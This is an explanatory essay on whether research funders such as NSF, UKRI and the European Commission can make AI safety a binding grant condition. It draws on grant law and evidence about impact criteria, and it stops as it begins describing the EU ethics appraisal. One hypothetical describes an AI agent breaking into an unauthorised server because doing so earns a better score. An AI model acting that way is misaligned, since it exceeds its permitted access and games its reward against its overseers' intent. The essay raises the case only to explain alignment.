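# Can public research funders make safety a binding condition of AI grants?

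## What can a public research funder require of the people it pays?

A public research funder is a government body that pays other organisations, mostly universities, to do research. Examples include the US National Science Foundation (NSF), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the European Commission, which together fund much academic research on artificial intelligence. They pay mainly through grants. Researchers propose projects, the funder chooses among them, and the winners accept certain terms. Some funders already ask applicants how their work will affect society. A funder could in principle go further and make AI safety one of the terms. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of control.

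The effect of such a term depends a good deal on how and when the funder writes it, as the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) found with security cameras. HUD gives grants to local housing authorities, which run public housing, for equipment to protect residents from crime. *Eyes on the poor* (2023), a Washington Post investigation, found that some authorities had used the equipment against residents. In Scott County, Virginia, cameras with facial recognition scanned everyone who walked past to find people barred from public housing. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, officials used software to search hours of recordings for movement near the doorways of tenants they suspected of breaking the rules on overnight guests. Authorities used footage to evict people, sometimes over minor matters. A HUD spokeswoman told the Post that the department had never intended this, but that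 it "is not a violation of the grant terms."

HUD told the US Commission on Civil Rights in its *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024) that it can give an authority that misuses funds 30 to 120 days to put things right, and can then impose sanctions. But nobody had misused the money in a way that would trigger sanctions. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of how US agencies govern AI through grants, begins with this episode and argues that HUD's real power lay in planning ahead.

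So HUD changed the terms of its next grant. In April 2023, shortly before the Post published, it made facial recognition an ineligible expense in its safety and security programme. Maxine Waters and Ayanna Pressley (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2023) urged HUD to prohibit the technology for surveillance throughout public and HUD-assisted housing. A year later the ban still covered only the one programme, and HUD was "exploring" others. HUD could only try to persuade housing authorities about cameras they had already installed. In September 2023 Richard Monocchio (2023), a senior HUD official, wrote to their directors and asked them to balance security against residents' privacy.

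### From the funding call to the final report

Research grants follow the same course as housing grants. Suppose a university lab wants three years of funding to train AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to find security flaws in software and write fixes for them. This is dual-use research, meaning that its results could be used for both good and harm. An agent that finds flaws for a system's owner can also find them for an attacker.

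A grant-funded lab has no customers, so safety is mostly a matter of how it runs its experiments and what it releases. Its experiments might escape the machines meant to contain them, and it may post results online for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. A company that sells an AI product has more control because it usually runs the product on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the product. Alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, applies to the lab's systems even if they are never sold. If the researchers tell an agent to probe one server and it breaks into a second because that earns a better score, they have an alignment problem.

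The lab's grant starts with a funding call, the public notice in which a funder says what it will pay for, who may apply and on what terms. In the US, this is called a notice of funding opportunity, or NOFO, and it has to describe the programme, the criteria for judging proposals, any restrictions on the money and the rules on eligibility. A safety duty is easiest to introduce at this stage, because nobody yet has a claim on the money and anyone who dislikes the terms can choose not to apply. American agencies seldom use their calls to set terms specific to AI. Bateyko and Levy read 407 AI-related calls and found AI-specific criteria or restrictions in nine.

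Next the lab writes its proposal, in which it might offer to keep its agents on machines with no internet connection. The proposal then goes to merit review, where reviewers, usually other researchers, judge it before the funder awards any money. They may rate it more highly because of the isolated machines. In the US the agency also assesses the applicant itself, including whether it has kept to the terms of past grants, so a lab can do well in merit review and badly in this second assessment. The federal rulebook, the eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2025), has separate sections for merit review, the applicant's risk, special conditions and signed certifications.

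The award comes next. It contains the terms that the university accepts by taking the money, and it is the last point at which the funder can easily set those terms alone. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the statute behind a programme first in authority, federal regulations second, and agency guidance and the terms of the individual grant last. An agency can therefore add a safety duty through its guidance or the grant's terms, but that duty cannot contradict the statute or federal regulations.

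During the project, the funder makes payments and the recipient submits reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR 200 Subpart D* (2025) requires the recipient's financial systems to include records that document its compliance with the award's terms. According to Bateyko and Levy, agencies make site visits and review reports, but they look for fraud more than they examine performance in depth, and they rarely use their power to take money back. When the project ends, the lab files its final reports and the funder closes the award. This timing is a problem for safety because a lab may well release its code and trained model just then, when the funder has almost nothing left to withhold.

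### Adding a duty after the award

Bateyko and Levy, citing the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Government's Authority to Impose Conditions on Grant Funds* (2017), write that agencies can rarely add new rules once funding has begun. The practical reason is that universities hire people and buy equipment based on the terms they accept, and would hesitate to do either if funders could change those terms at will. New rules therefore tend to apply to future awards. When NSF revised its grant policies after a recent executive order on grant oversight, it applied the revisions to assistance awarded on or after the effective date. If a funder discovers a new hazard in the second year of the flaw-finding project, it may have to wait for the lab's next application to add a rule addressing it.

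Funders can get around this, though the better ways require planning ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* describes terms that an agency attaches to a single recipient, often one it considers high-risk. The agency may pay only in arrears, ask for more detailed financial reports, or withhold permission to start the next phase until the recipient has shown acceptable performance. A phase gate would suit the flaw-finding agents well. The lab would run them on copies of old software for the first year, and on live systems only after showing that they stay within their limits. But an agency generally needs a reason to single out one recipient. The Energy Department's rule, *Special award conditions* (eCFR, 2026), lists failure to conform to the terms of an award as one such reason. A funder that wants the gate for every lab in a programme, including those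 with spotless records, should put it in the funding call.

The funder could also choose a cooperative agreement, which is similar to a grant except that agency staff work alongside the recipient. They can oversee the project as it goes, but the agency would need staff who understand the work.

A funder that can end a grant even when the recipient has complied with its terms has some leverage in the middle of a project, since it can make the lab choose between accepting a new safety duty and losing the grant. Under the 2013 federal guidance, an agency could end an award on its own initiative only if the recipient had broken the terms. Revisions in 2020 and 2024 let it end one that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). NSF's general grant conditions have included such a power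 since at least November 2020. This power is close to termination for convenience, which is the right to end an award whenever doing so suits the funder.

A rule that the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed in May 2026 would go further. *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants* (Singh, 2026) reports the American Hospital Association's reading that agencies could modify awards unilaterally as policy priorities shift. Congress has barred the office from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. NSF has removed language based on the proposal from its own draft rulebook, and *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) thanks the agency for doing so.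 Under the proposed rule, an agency could add an AI safety duty to a running grant, but could remove one just as easily.

### Criterion, condition, certification, assurance

People who discuss "safety requirements" for grants often confuse four things, which differ in who makes a promise and what happens if that promise is not kept.

A review criterion is a standard reviewers use to score proposals before the award. Suppose a funding call offers marks for a good plan to prevent misuse, and a lab wins a grant with such a plan but doesn't follow it. The lab has not broken the terms of the award unless the funder included the plan in them. The same is true of an impact criterion, a review criterion about a project's effects on society, such as NSF's "broader impacts". A criterion can still change which projects win and perhaps what applicants think about while writing. It can also produce boilerplate,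 standard text that satisfies the requirement without changing the research.

A grant condition is a term of the award that the recipient must meet to receive or keep the money. For example, the lab's award could require it to test, before releasing a trained agent, whether the agent can break into a standard set of protected systems, and to send the funder the results. If the lab releases the agent untested, it is in breach, however well its proposal scored.

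A certification is a signed statement, for example by a university official, that the lab carried out the test before release. A false certification can bring legal liability whether or not the agent does any harm, which tends to make the signer more careful. But a certification doesn't show whether the test was any good, and a false one won't be discovered unless somebody checks it against the facts.

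An assurance is a much broader commitment, in which a whole institution makes a standing promise to follow a set of rules in return for being eligible for funds. The university might promise that a committee will examine every AI project on campus that uses the funder's money, whether or not the professor has heard of the rules. The funder can then inspect one committee instead of two hundred labs. It can also threaten an institutional sanction, which penalizes the whole university and not only the project that broke the rules. That threat would give university administrators a strong interest in how the flaw-finding lab behaves, even if they would never read its proposal.

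Funding calls don't always make clear which expectations are binding. Bateyko and Levy describe Point Cloud City, a programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for indoor maps made with lasers. In the programme description, the agency expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn the people in the building. Its review criteria covered this only through a general reference to the programme's goals, so it was unclear whether laser safety was a requirement, a way to earn marks, or advice. Bateyko and Levy argue that mandatory words such as "must" in a programme description, together with marks for meeting the programme's objectives, can amount to a condition in practice. But they also warn that agencies may lose track of rules they impose this way and enforce them inconsistently. A lab could also dispute whether such a rule binds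 it.

### What makes a condition binding

A grant condition is binding if it states a duty that can be checked, someone checks that the duty is met, and a breach has a consequence. Many grant conditions are not binding in practice.

The housing cameras show why a binding condition needs a duty, a way to check compliance and consequences for a breach. Before April 2023 HUD could set deadlines and impose sanctions, but housing authorities had no duty regarding facial recognition that they could breach. The ban created one that was fairly easy to check, since an auditor can look for facial recognition on an invoice. Checking remained weak, however. HUD told the Commission on Civil Rights that it keeps no list of the authorities that use facial recognition, that the public housing programme has more than 2,700 authorities, and that they do not share their surveillance data with it. The ban also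 covered only what the grant could buy. An authority that bought ordinary cameras and searched the footage for overnight guests, as officials did in New Bedford, would not obviously breach it.

For the flaw-finding lab, the condition "The recipient shall conduct its research responsibly and with due regard to AI safety" fails because two honest inspectors could watch the same experiment and disagree about whether the lab had complied. "The recipient shall run its agents only on machines without an internet connection" is much better, because an inspector can check the machines or the network logs. But the inspector needs to know what a network log is, which a grants officer may not. If the inspector finds an internet connection, the funder must respond, for example by holding back the next payment or stopping the experiment until the lab has fixed the fault.

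A condition can pass the test and still be unwise. A lab could keep every machine offline during the project, satisfy the inspector, and then post a dangerous agent on the internet the day after the project ends. Funders are strongly tempted to write enforceable conditions that require the wrong thing, because the easiest things to check, such as a form, a signature or a training course, are often only loosely related to the harm.

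### Funding safety and requiring it

A funder can also spend money on safety directly. Bateyko and Levy mention a 2024 State Department grant to reduce the risks of AI-enabled chemical design. Such programmes pay some researchers to study a danger, and they may produce the tests that a condition would later need. But they put no duty on anyone else, so the flaw-finding lab could carry on as before even with a well-funded safety group in the same building.

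A safety condition would apply to the flaw-finding lab and to others whose researchers did not come to the funder to work on safety and may think it irrelevant to their work. That makes it harder to ask for than a new research programme, which attracts volunteers. The condition would also apply to safety researchers. A team that studies how AI could help someone design a poison has to handle some dangerous results of its own, and the funder cannot tell from the grant's good purpose whether the team is handling them carefully.

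## Has the US broader impacts criterion changed what researchers do?

Since 1997, NSF has asked applicants in every field to explain how their work will benefit society. Many of them only want to study soil microbes or prove theorems, and do not see benefiting society as their job. A funder that wanted AI researchers to attend to safety would face much the same attitude, so NSF's "broader impacts" criterion is a useful precedent. Researchers have clearly learned to write the broader impacts section. Nobody has shown that the criterion leads them to do much they would not have done anyway, though the evidence is too weak to show that it does not.

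### From tiebreaker to criterion

NSF considered the usefulness of research long before 1997. Roberts (2009), in *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research*, quotes a 1967 directive from the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, which allowed potential applications to decide "on rare occasions" between proposals of similar scientific merit. According to a timeline in the Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), NSF had one review criterion in 1951, five in 1967, eleven in 1974 and four in 1981. One of the 1981 criteria was the relevance of the research to society.

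In 1993 Congress passed a law that made federal agencies evaluate their programmes and account for the results. Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, describe NSF's 1997 system for reviewing proposals as its response. The system had two criteria: intellectual merit, meaning the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts. NSF listed five ways to satisfy the broader impacts criterion: teaching and training, wider participation by underrepresented groups, better infrastructure for research, broad dissemination of results, and benefits to society at large. Applicants could choose any of these, so a physicist who already planned to train two graduate students could cite that training.

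At first many people ignored the new criterion. Roberts recounts a 2001 National Academy of Public Administration study of the reviews of 25 proposals, in which only about a quarter of the reviewers discussed broader impacts. From October 2002 NSF sent back, unreviewed, any proposal that failed to mention them. By 2005 nearly all applicants complied, and NSF returned only 325 of 28,676 proposals for this reason. But applicants could apparently win funding with an answer that didn't address the criterion. In nine of the 294 summaries of funded projects that Roberts read, the researchers gave the advance of knowledge itself as their broader impact, which NSF's other criterion covers.

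NSF tightened the rules in 2013, and reviewers now ask the same five questions about the broader impacts plan as about the science. NSF's *Broader Impacts* page lists them: whether the activities could benefit society, whether they are original, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, whether the people are qualified, and whether they have the resources. The activities can be the research itself or something that runs alongside it.

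The lab that trains AI agents to find software flaws could easily meet the broader impacts criterion by promising to supervise two doctoral students, run a summer workshop for schoolteachers and share its tools with companies that need to fix their software. These activities are worthwhile, but almost any AI lab could promise them.

### How much the answer counts

Federal law requires NSF to keep intellectual merit and broader impacts as the basis for judging proposals, as the UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) points out. In a survey of NSF staff reported in the National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations* (2025), 61% put more weight on intellectual merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% put more weight on broader impacts. Nearly all (96%) thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit,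 but only 53% thought so of broader impacts. More than 200 people answered each question. These figures are for staff, not outside reviewers, who may see things differently.

Watts and colleagues had access to NSF's confidential files. They sampled 316 proposals that ecologists and other environmental biologists had submitted between 2000 and 2010, half of them successful, and recorded which of the five kinds of activity each one contained. The successful proposals had 534 activities and the rejected ones 485, or about 3.4 against 3.1 per proposal. This small difference need not mean that the activities helped anyone win a grant, since a well-organised applicant may write a better plan for both the science and the outreach. In the category of benefits to society, which seems closest to the criterion's purpose, the successful proposals had about 17% fewer activities than the rejected ones.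 The panels' written summaries also mentioned fewer activities than the proposals contained. Applicants could not expect that putting real effort into this part of the proposal would do much to improve their chances of a grant.

Grantees also faced few consequences after the award. *How broad are our broader impacts?* (Nadkarni and Stasch, 2013) found little evidence that anyone gained from fulfilling the criterion or suffered for disregarding it. NSF's programme officers could read a grantee's progress reports, but the reviewers of the grantee's next proposal could not, and had to rely on what the grantee chose to put in a short passage about earlier grants.

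The 2013 rules did require grantees to report the results of the activities they had promised, and an official can check whether they have reported. But it's hard to find any consequence for a grantee who reports that a promised workshop never took place. In February 2026, the National Science Board still said NSF needed to establish consistent measures of outcomes.

### What researchers plan

Roberts examined whether researchers who wrote about benefits to society had any plan for delivering them, such as sharing useful findings with traffic engineers. She studied the public summaries of 294 three-year grants that NSF awarded between October 2006 and September 2008, with 42 from each of seven parts of the agency. She included only summaries that used the phrase "broader impacts" or something close to it, so her sample leans towards people who took the criterion seriously.

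Among these researchers, 43% named a possible benefit to society, such as a use in industry or policy, and 37% planned to take their results to people outside academia. Only 14% did both, while about 16% would be expected to if the two were unrelated. So researchers who named a benefit were no more likely than the others to plan to tell potential users about their work. In mathematics and the physical sciences, about a third of the researchers named a use, and none of those who did planned to take their results outside academia. Most computer scientists named a use, but few planned to reach the people who might benefit.

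Roberts suspects that some researchers choose a project out of curiosity and then add a use to justify it. She observes that naming a possible benefit is the only way to meet the criterion without committing to do anything. But her figures for biology are a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from proposals. Fewer than one in five biologists named a use, yet about half planned to take their results outside academia. Roberts suggests that they may have left out medical benefits for fear of seeming better suited to funding from the National Institutes of Health, which has far more money.

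Nadkarni and Stasch did a similar exercise for a single field, reading the abstracts of 296 ecosystem research grants from 2000 to 2009. Teaching and training made up 37% of the planned activities, benefits to society 13% and work with underrepresented groups 11%. Students were by far the most common intended audience, while policymakers, who decide what happens to the ecosystems, made up 2%. Nadkarni and Stasch conclude that NSF was mainly rewarding activities "that scientists traditionally conduct anyway".

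One of their results looks more hopeful. Abstracts mentioned broader impacts in 50% of grants that had already ended and 85% of those still running. This difference may overstate the effect of the 2002 rule, because some researchers may have started copying into their abstracts what they had been putting in their proposals all along. Watts and colleagues later obtained the full proposals for 280 of the same 296 grants and found at least one broader impacts activity in 96% of the proposals but only 66% of the abstracts. The proposals contained about two and a half times as many activities. Roberts's figures have the same limitation, since she too had only the public summaries.

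### What researchers report

Watts and colleagues also compared the 158 successful proposals with what the researchers later reported to NSF. At first sight, the researchers seemed to have done what they proposed, since they had proposed 534 kinds of activity and reported 506. In two categories, dissemination and infrastructure, they reported slightly more than they had proposed.

The exception was work with underrepresented groups, which included ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and women above undergraduate level. Researchers proposed such work in 82 projects and reported it in 39. For 47 of the 82 projects that proposed it, the reports did not mention it.

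Some of the promised activities missing from the reports may still have taken place. When interpreting their main result, Watts and colleagues assume that an unreported activity either did not happen or did not go well. Elsewhere in the article, they say that many of the gaps are probably "false negatives", because researchers did not realise how much NSF cared. For some projects they had to use an annual report in place of a final one, so the researchers may still have had time to do what they had promised. A researcher might also have hired a student from one of these groups without mentioning it in the report.

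Still, careless reporting should have reduced the numbers in every category, and it didn't. The missing activity was the one that depended most on other people. A professor can put data online alone, but cannot fill a summer field course with students who need the summer to earn money, one of the obstacles Watts and colleagues describe. They attribute much of the gap to good intentions and poor planning. I see no reason to think the researchers were insincere, and part of the gap is probably real.

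In *From intent to impact*, Woodson and Boutilier (2023) studied a later period and all of NSF. They compared the abstracts of a representative sample of grants from 2014 to 2017 with the project outcome reports that researchers file at the end. The reports contained significantly fewer broader impacts than the abstracts, in every part of NSF and for nearly every type of impact. Only impacts on already advantaged groups were more common in the reports. These grants came after the 2013 reforms, so the new duty to report had evidently not closed the gap.

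The size of the real shortfall is unclear. If abstracts in this period still left out much of what was in the proposals, researchers had promised more than Woodson and Boutilier could count. But outcome reports may also leave out much of what researchers did. Woodson and Boutilier decline to conclude that scientists are "delinquent or disingenuous", and doubt that current methods capture the quality of an impact at all. A count does not distinguish a single school visit from a ten-year partnership with a school.

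### What they would have done anyway

Even if every researcher had kept every promise, the criterion might have changed nothing, because professors already taught students and gave public lectures before 1997. Finding out would require a comparison group of similar researchers who had not been asked about broader impacts. None of these studies has one, and there is no obvious candidate because NSF made the change for all its applicants at once.

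Watts and colleagues came nearest to answering this question because they had the rejected proposals, but they did not track what the rejected applicants did next, so we don't know how many ran their summer schools without NSF money. Even comparing them with successful applicants would not separate the effect of having to keep a promise from the effect of having a grant to pay for it, because the successful applicants had both.

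Roberts makes two rough comparisons. In a 1986 survey, 53% of NSF-funded researchers believed that their work had practical implications, while 43% of her own sample, some twenty years later, named a possible benefit to society. She infers that the 1997 criterion did not make researchers discuss uses more than the earlier criteria had. But the two figures are not quite comparable, because ticking a box in a survey is easier than defending a claim in a proposal. She also cites a survey of more than 1,500 Canadian researchers, in which 27% said they had taken results to people outside academia. In her sample, 37% planned to do so. Since the Canadian figure covers past activity rather than plans, we can't conclude much from the ten-point difference either.

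### The case for the criterion

Defenders of the criterion can say that its main benefit was making outreach a legitimate part of a scientist's job, and that counting activities misses this. NSF grants can support activities that complement the research, so a researcher can budget for a museum exhibit or a teachers' workshop instead of organising it unpaid at weekends. This matters most to scientists who already wanted to do such work but got no credit for it from their departments. Watts and colleagues report that many people welcomed the criterion as overdue recognition for these scientists.

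Universities have also assigned staff to help researchers with broader impacts. UC Davis's proposal development staff, for example, publish advice on designing broader impacts activities. A specialist who knows the local schools can save fifty professors from each having to find one, and the National Science Board encouraged universities to coordinate activities in this way. But hiring someone to improve proposals may lead to better proposals without increasing the amount of outreach.

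The culture may have shifted as well. *NSF and Public Accountability* (2011) reported that scientists had grown more comfortable with the criterion, "with some grumbling". The American Physical Society's *APS welcomes the release of new NSB Merit Review Report* (2026) calls public engagement a core practice of science rather than an optional extra, though a learned society's official position may not be what its members think under deadline pressure.

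Some scientists never accepted the criterion, and Nadkarni and Stasch quote one verdict on it as "confusing, burdensome, inappropriate, [and] counterproductive". Other critics think NSF has never really tried it. ASTC, the association of science and technology centres, argues that the great public benefits of NSF's research have often been by-products of excellent science, and that NSF could gain a good deal by considering the criterion fully. Watts and colleagues give some support to both views. They write that before 2013 researchers often treated the criterion's five categories as a checklist and proposed as many activities as they could, sometimes regardless of whether they could carry them out.

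The defenders are probably right that money and staff make outreach easier, and a study that counts activities grant by grant would miss a new office or a slow change in attitudes. But nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the criterion, which is a problem for defenders and critics alike. Roberts would make taking results to the public optional. She would offer extra grants to researchers who want to do it well, and would have experts judge their plans.

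### Benefits beside the research, and harms nowhere

An AI safety requirement would have to change the research itself, such as how the flaw-finding lab isolates its agents, and broader impacts activities mostly don't do that. Woodson and Boutilier also examined the abstracts of 300 nanotechnology grants from 2013 to 2017 to see whether the work would help marginalised communities or reduce inequality. They counted 109 grants as inclusive. In only 9 of them was the inclusive part intrinsic to the research, as it would be if a team set out to design a low-cost water filter for poor households. In 102 it was directly related to the research but not intrinsic to it, and 99 of those involved efforts to bring more women and minorities into science. (Some grants had both kinds.) These efforts may be worthwhile, but a lab can recruit a more varied group of students without changing its experiments.

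NSF's five review questions also cover only a project's benefits and the plan and people that will deliver them, not what might go wrong. Roberts's examples of research with a clear use include a computer science project on analysing images and video. Its benefits to society were better retrieval from digital libraries and better video surveillance. The public housing tenants of New Bedford might have considered the surveillance a harm.

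The flaw-finding lab could likewise cite national security, which is on NSF's list of desirable outcomes, and never mention that attackers might use its agents. A conscientious reviewer might raise this, since a project that helps criminals has less potential to benefit society. But NSF doesn't prompt reviewers to consider misuse, and the reviewer may be an expert in software testing who has never thought about it. NSF does have separate rules for some dangerous research, mainly in biology.

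NSF could easily add a sixth question, about harms. Judging by the other five, nearly every applicant would answer it, universities would help them answer it well, and NSF would know little about what they did afterwards. The question would also be harder to answer honestly than one about benefits, because exaggerating a project's benefits only makes an applicant look enthusiastic, while being frank about its dangers may lose them the grant to someone less candid.

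### A new administration, and a new name

NSF has changed what it wants from the criterion since 2025. Its April 2025 Statement of Priorities said that efforts to broaden participation in science must create opportunities for all Americans and not favour some groups over others. NSF's current examples of desirable outcomes include education, the scientific workforce, economic competitiveness and national security, but not the participation of underrepresented groups, which was on the 1997 list. Applicants are wondering how they can "discuss broadening participation and still get funded", according to UC Davis' *NSF Update*. The university advises them to design programmes around characteristics that the law does not protect, which in practice excludes race and sex.

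This is decent evidence that applicants pay attention to the criterion when they think a wrong answer could lose them the grant. It also shows the risk of relying on such a criterion for a long-term purpose. Researchers had spent more than two decades learning to write about underrepresented groups when NSF reversed its advice within months of a change of government.

The National Science Board had been reviewing the criteria since 2022. A former chair of the board wrote in *Merit Review* (2025) that it was no longer enough to tell the public "trust us, good things will happen." In December 2025 the board recommended keeping both criteria but renaming the second "Societal Benefits", with more emphasis on economic competitiveness and national security. The proposed name is clearer, and it makes it even more obvious that applicants need not discuss harms.

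NSF (2025) announced that the board expected to spend the following year working with the agency on the changes. On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 board members, according to AERA's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026).

Under that summer's draft of NSF's rulebook, an "NSF leadership official" would have to approve each funding recommendation. The UC Office of the President objected that NSF had not defined this official, and asked the agency to confirm that the official could not replace the two published criteria with unpublished ones.

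In September 2026 Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, set out a different approach. The plan in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) would put programmes to train scientists in a separate portfolio from those that pay for discoveries. This could matter a good deal to applicants, because training students has been the most common way to satisfy the broader impacts criterion. Stone also promised funding that lets researchers follow their curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". NSF still tells the same researchers that a discussion of broader impacts is "a critical component of any proposal".

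## Have British and European impact and ethics requirements done better?

UKRI applicants have not had to write an impact statement since March 2020. NSF could not drop its own requirement without a change in the law. Britain's research councils, now part of UKRI, introduced the statement in 2009 and called it Pathways to Impact. It had two parts, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*: a two-page plan for reaching people outside academia who might use the research, and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how. Like NSF, the councils asked about benefits and said little about harms.

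The councils did let applicants who saw no route to impact use the space to explain why, and they insisted that excellent research came first. Many academics seem not to have trusted this. Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, drew on the reflections of 50 academics in the UK and in Australia, where applicants faced a similar demand. "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies," one British professor told them. Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) report in *Impact sensationalism*, their summary of the work, that others called their projections of impact "illusions" and "made up stories". Academics in theoretical subjects felt the most strain. An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to go along with the practice would get into trouble with the head of department. An Australian lecturer, however, thought it took only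 a bit of imagination and involved no lying.

Fifty interviews can't show how common the exaggeration was. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far, and that expert reviewers have a sharp sense of what is plausible. He may well be right about the wildest claims, but reviewers can do little about a plausible claim that the applicant doesn't believe. Some of the academics said that impact did not decide how they assessed other people's proposals, and others said it did. An applicant who didn't know which kind of reviewer to expect had good reason to exaggerate.

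UKRI eventually concluded that the statements did little to help it make funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, give a second reason, that UKRI wanted researchers to build impact into the project instead of treating it separately. So impact remained one of the assessment criteria, and the University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers to cover it in the case for support, the main part of the proposal. Two years later, Research Professional News (2022) reported that UKRI was consulting on what role impact should play in proposals.

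In principle, dropping the required statement lets us compare what researchers did for the public with and without it, which NSF's criterion has never allowed. But the requirement ended in the month Britain went into lockdown, when researchers had to stop visiting schools and museums anyway.

### Paying for impact afterwards

Britain also pays universities for impact that has already happened. Every few years, panels in the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grade each university's research, and the grades affect how much public money the university gets. Part of the grade depends on impact case studies, which are short accounts, with evidence, of how the university's research changed something outside academia. Because universities must document these past effects, they are harder to invent than the future benefits in a grant proposal, which a professor can make up with little risk.

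Universities respond to the REF. *Hobson's choice*, a study of academics' writing at three English universities, reports that most universities and departments have strategies for getting staff to produce work that will score well. Some set targets for the number of articles or books, or reward publication in prestigious journals. These policies concern publications, not impact, but they show that a payment to an institution can affect individual academics' work. NSF's criterion puts much less pressure on universities.

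There is less evidence that the REF has made research more useful. *The politics of research impact* uses interviews with 51 British and Australian academics to describe the effects they perceived. Impact policies can make the use of public money more visible, but they also raise concerns about unintended effects on the nature and quality of research. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe (2016), in *Selling 'impact'*, examined what reviewers thought an impact case study needed and what counted in one. *Competitive accountability* explores the testimony of researchers who feature in case studies, and finds a gap between how they see themselves and the part they play in these accounts. Universities also have a strong incentive to credit their own academics with the impact and to present outside partners as merely confirming it.

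Interviews like these can show what academics think the REF rewards, but not how much of the impact would have happened without it. The case studies can't show this either, because universities choose their best examples.

The REF would also be hard to adapt to safety. A university can use patients and records to show the impact of a new medical test, but a lab that prevents an accident has nothing to put in a case study. If the flaw-finding lab kept its agents contained for three years, its university could hardly prove that they would otherwise have escaped. A university also would not submit a case study about a lab whose agents did escape.

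### Asking scientists about harm

Around 2009, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of UKRI, required a risk register from applicants to a funding call on nanoscience (the engineering of extremely small structures) for capturing and using carbon dioxide. Applicants had to list possible effects on health, the environment and society, along with any ethical concerns, and judge how serious and how uncertain each risk was. According to EPSRC (2010), other researchers reviewed the registers and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion.

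Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, found that the applicants were cautious. Most of the risks they listed were to researchers' health, from making and handling nanoparticles or building prototypes. Few applicants mentioned wider environmental effects, and none identified a future effect on society.

One explanation is that scientists write about the hazards they know. According to Prunkl and colleagues, those who had listed minor risks said in interviews that they had no guidance on how to assess larger ones and felt "out of their depth". But laboratory safety is also a convenient subject for grant applicants, because every lab has such risks and procedures for handling them.

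Some nanoscience teams did better. They brought in people from other disciplines and planned to study the technology's effects during the work, so that they could change course if a problem emerged. The social science council's offer to pay for high-quality social science within the projects must have helped. It is less clear that the register caused any of this, since the teams that recruited social scientists may already have cared about those effects.

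EPSRC discussed the results in April 2010 with academics, companies and other funders, who broadly supported the idea but thought it should apply to whole programmes rather than single projects. This seems sensible for effects on society, because a chemist with a three-year grant is poorly placed to judge whether the prospect of carbon capture will make governments less willing to cut emissions. The participants also said that peer review, monitoring and evaluation needed more thought.

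The trial was an early attempt at what became known as responsible innovation, or responsible research and innovation. The idea is that researchers should think about the consequences of their work while they can still change it, and involve people outside science in doing so. EPSRC published a policy on it in 2013 and has since asked researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, found that the idea had taken hold inside EPSRC before 2013. They found much less sign of it among researchers in universities, where it competed with other views of what scientists are responsible for.

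### Responsible research in Horizon 2020

The European Commission adopted the same idea for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. It declared responsible research and innovation a concern for the whole programme and divided it into six themes: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics, and governance. It also spent €1.88 billion on more than 1,100 projects related to these themes.

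Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, examined how far Horizon 2020 put the policy into practice. They read the programme's documents, from strategy papers to funding calls and evaluation forms, and interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups. They also searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects, nearly all that the programme had funded by then, for ten to twelve keywords on each theme.

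They found that the policy was prominent in the strategy papers, weaker in the funding calls and largely absent from the criteria for judging proposals, so applicants would have had little reason to think about it. Many people who used the phrase "responsible research and innovation" did so without understanding it, or as an "empty signifier". In an earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, the vast majority did not know the concept.

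The keyword search is the weakest part of the study, because a team can take great care over ethics without mentioning it among the project's objectives, or add the right words to an ordinary proposal. Novitzky and colleagues also stress that unfamiliarity with the concept does not make researchers irresponsible. Their finding about the evaluation criteria is more reliable because it does not require inferring what researchers did from what they wrote.

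Novitzky (2020), in *Needed*, concluded that the Commission should make societal values and ethics a mandatory part of funding calls, selection criteria and the assessment of results. This resembles the complaint that NSF never really tried its broader impacts criterion, and it is a largely fair criticism of Horizon 2020. But EPSRC did show its risk register to reviewers and a funding panel, and most applicants still wrote about laboratory safety. Adding a topic to the selection criteria gets applicants to write about it, but they also need to know something about it, and somebody has to care whether they meant what they wrote.

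### The EU ethics appraisal, step by step

The Commission's separate ethics procedure comes much closer to a binding condition, because part of what an applicant writes becomes part of the contract. The current version applies to Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027. *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (European Commission, 2021) sets out the steps.

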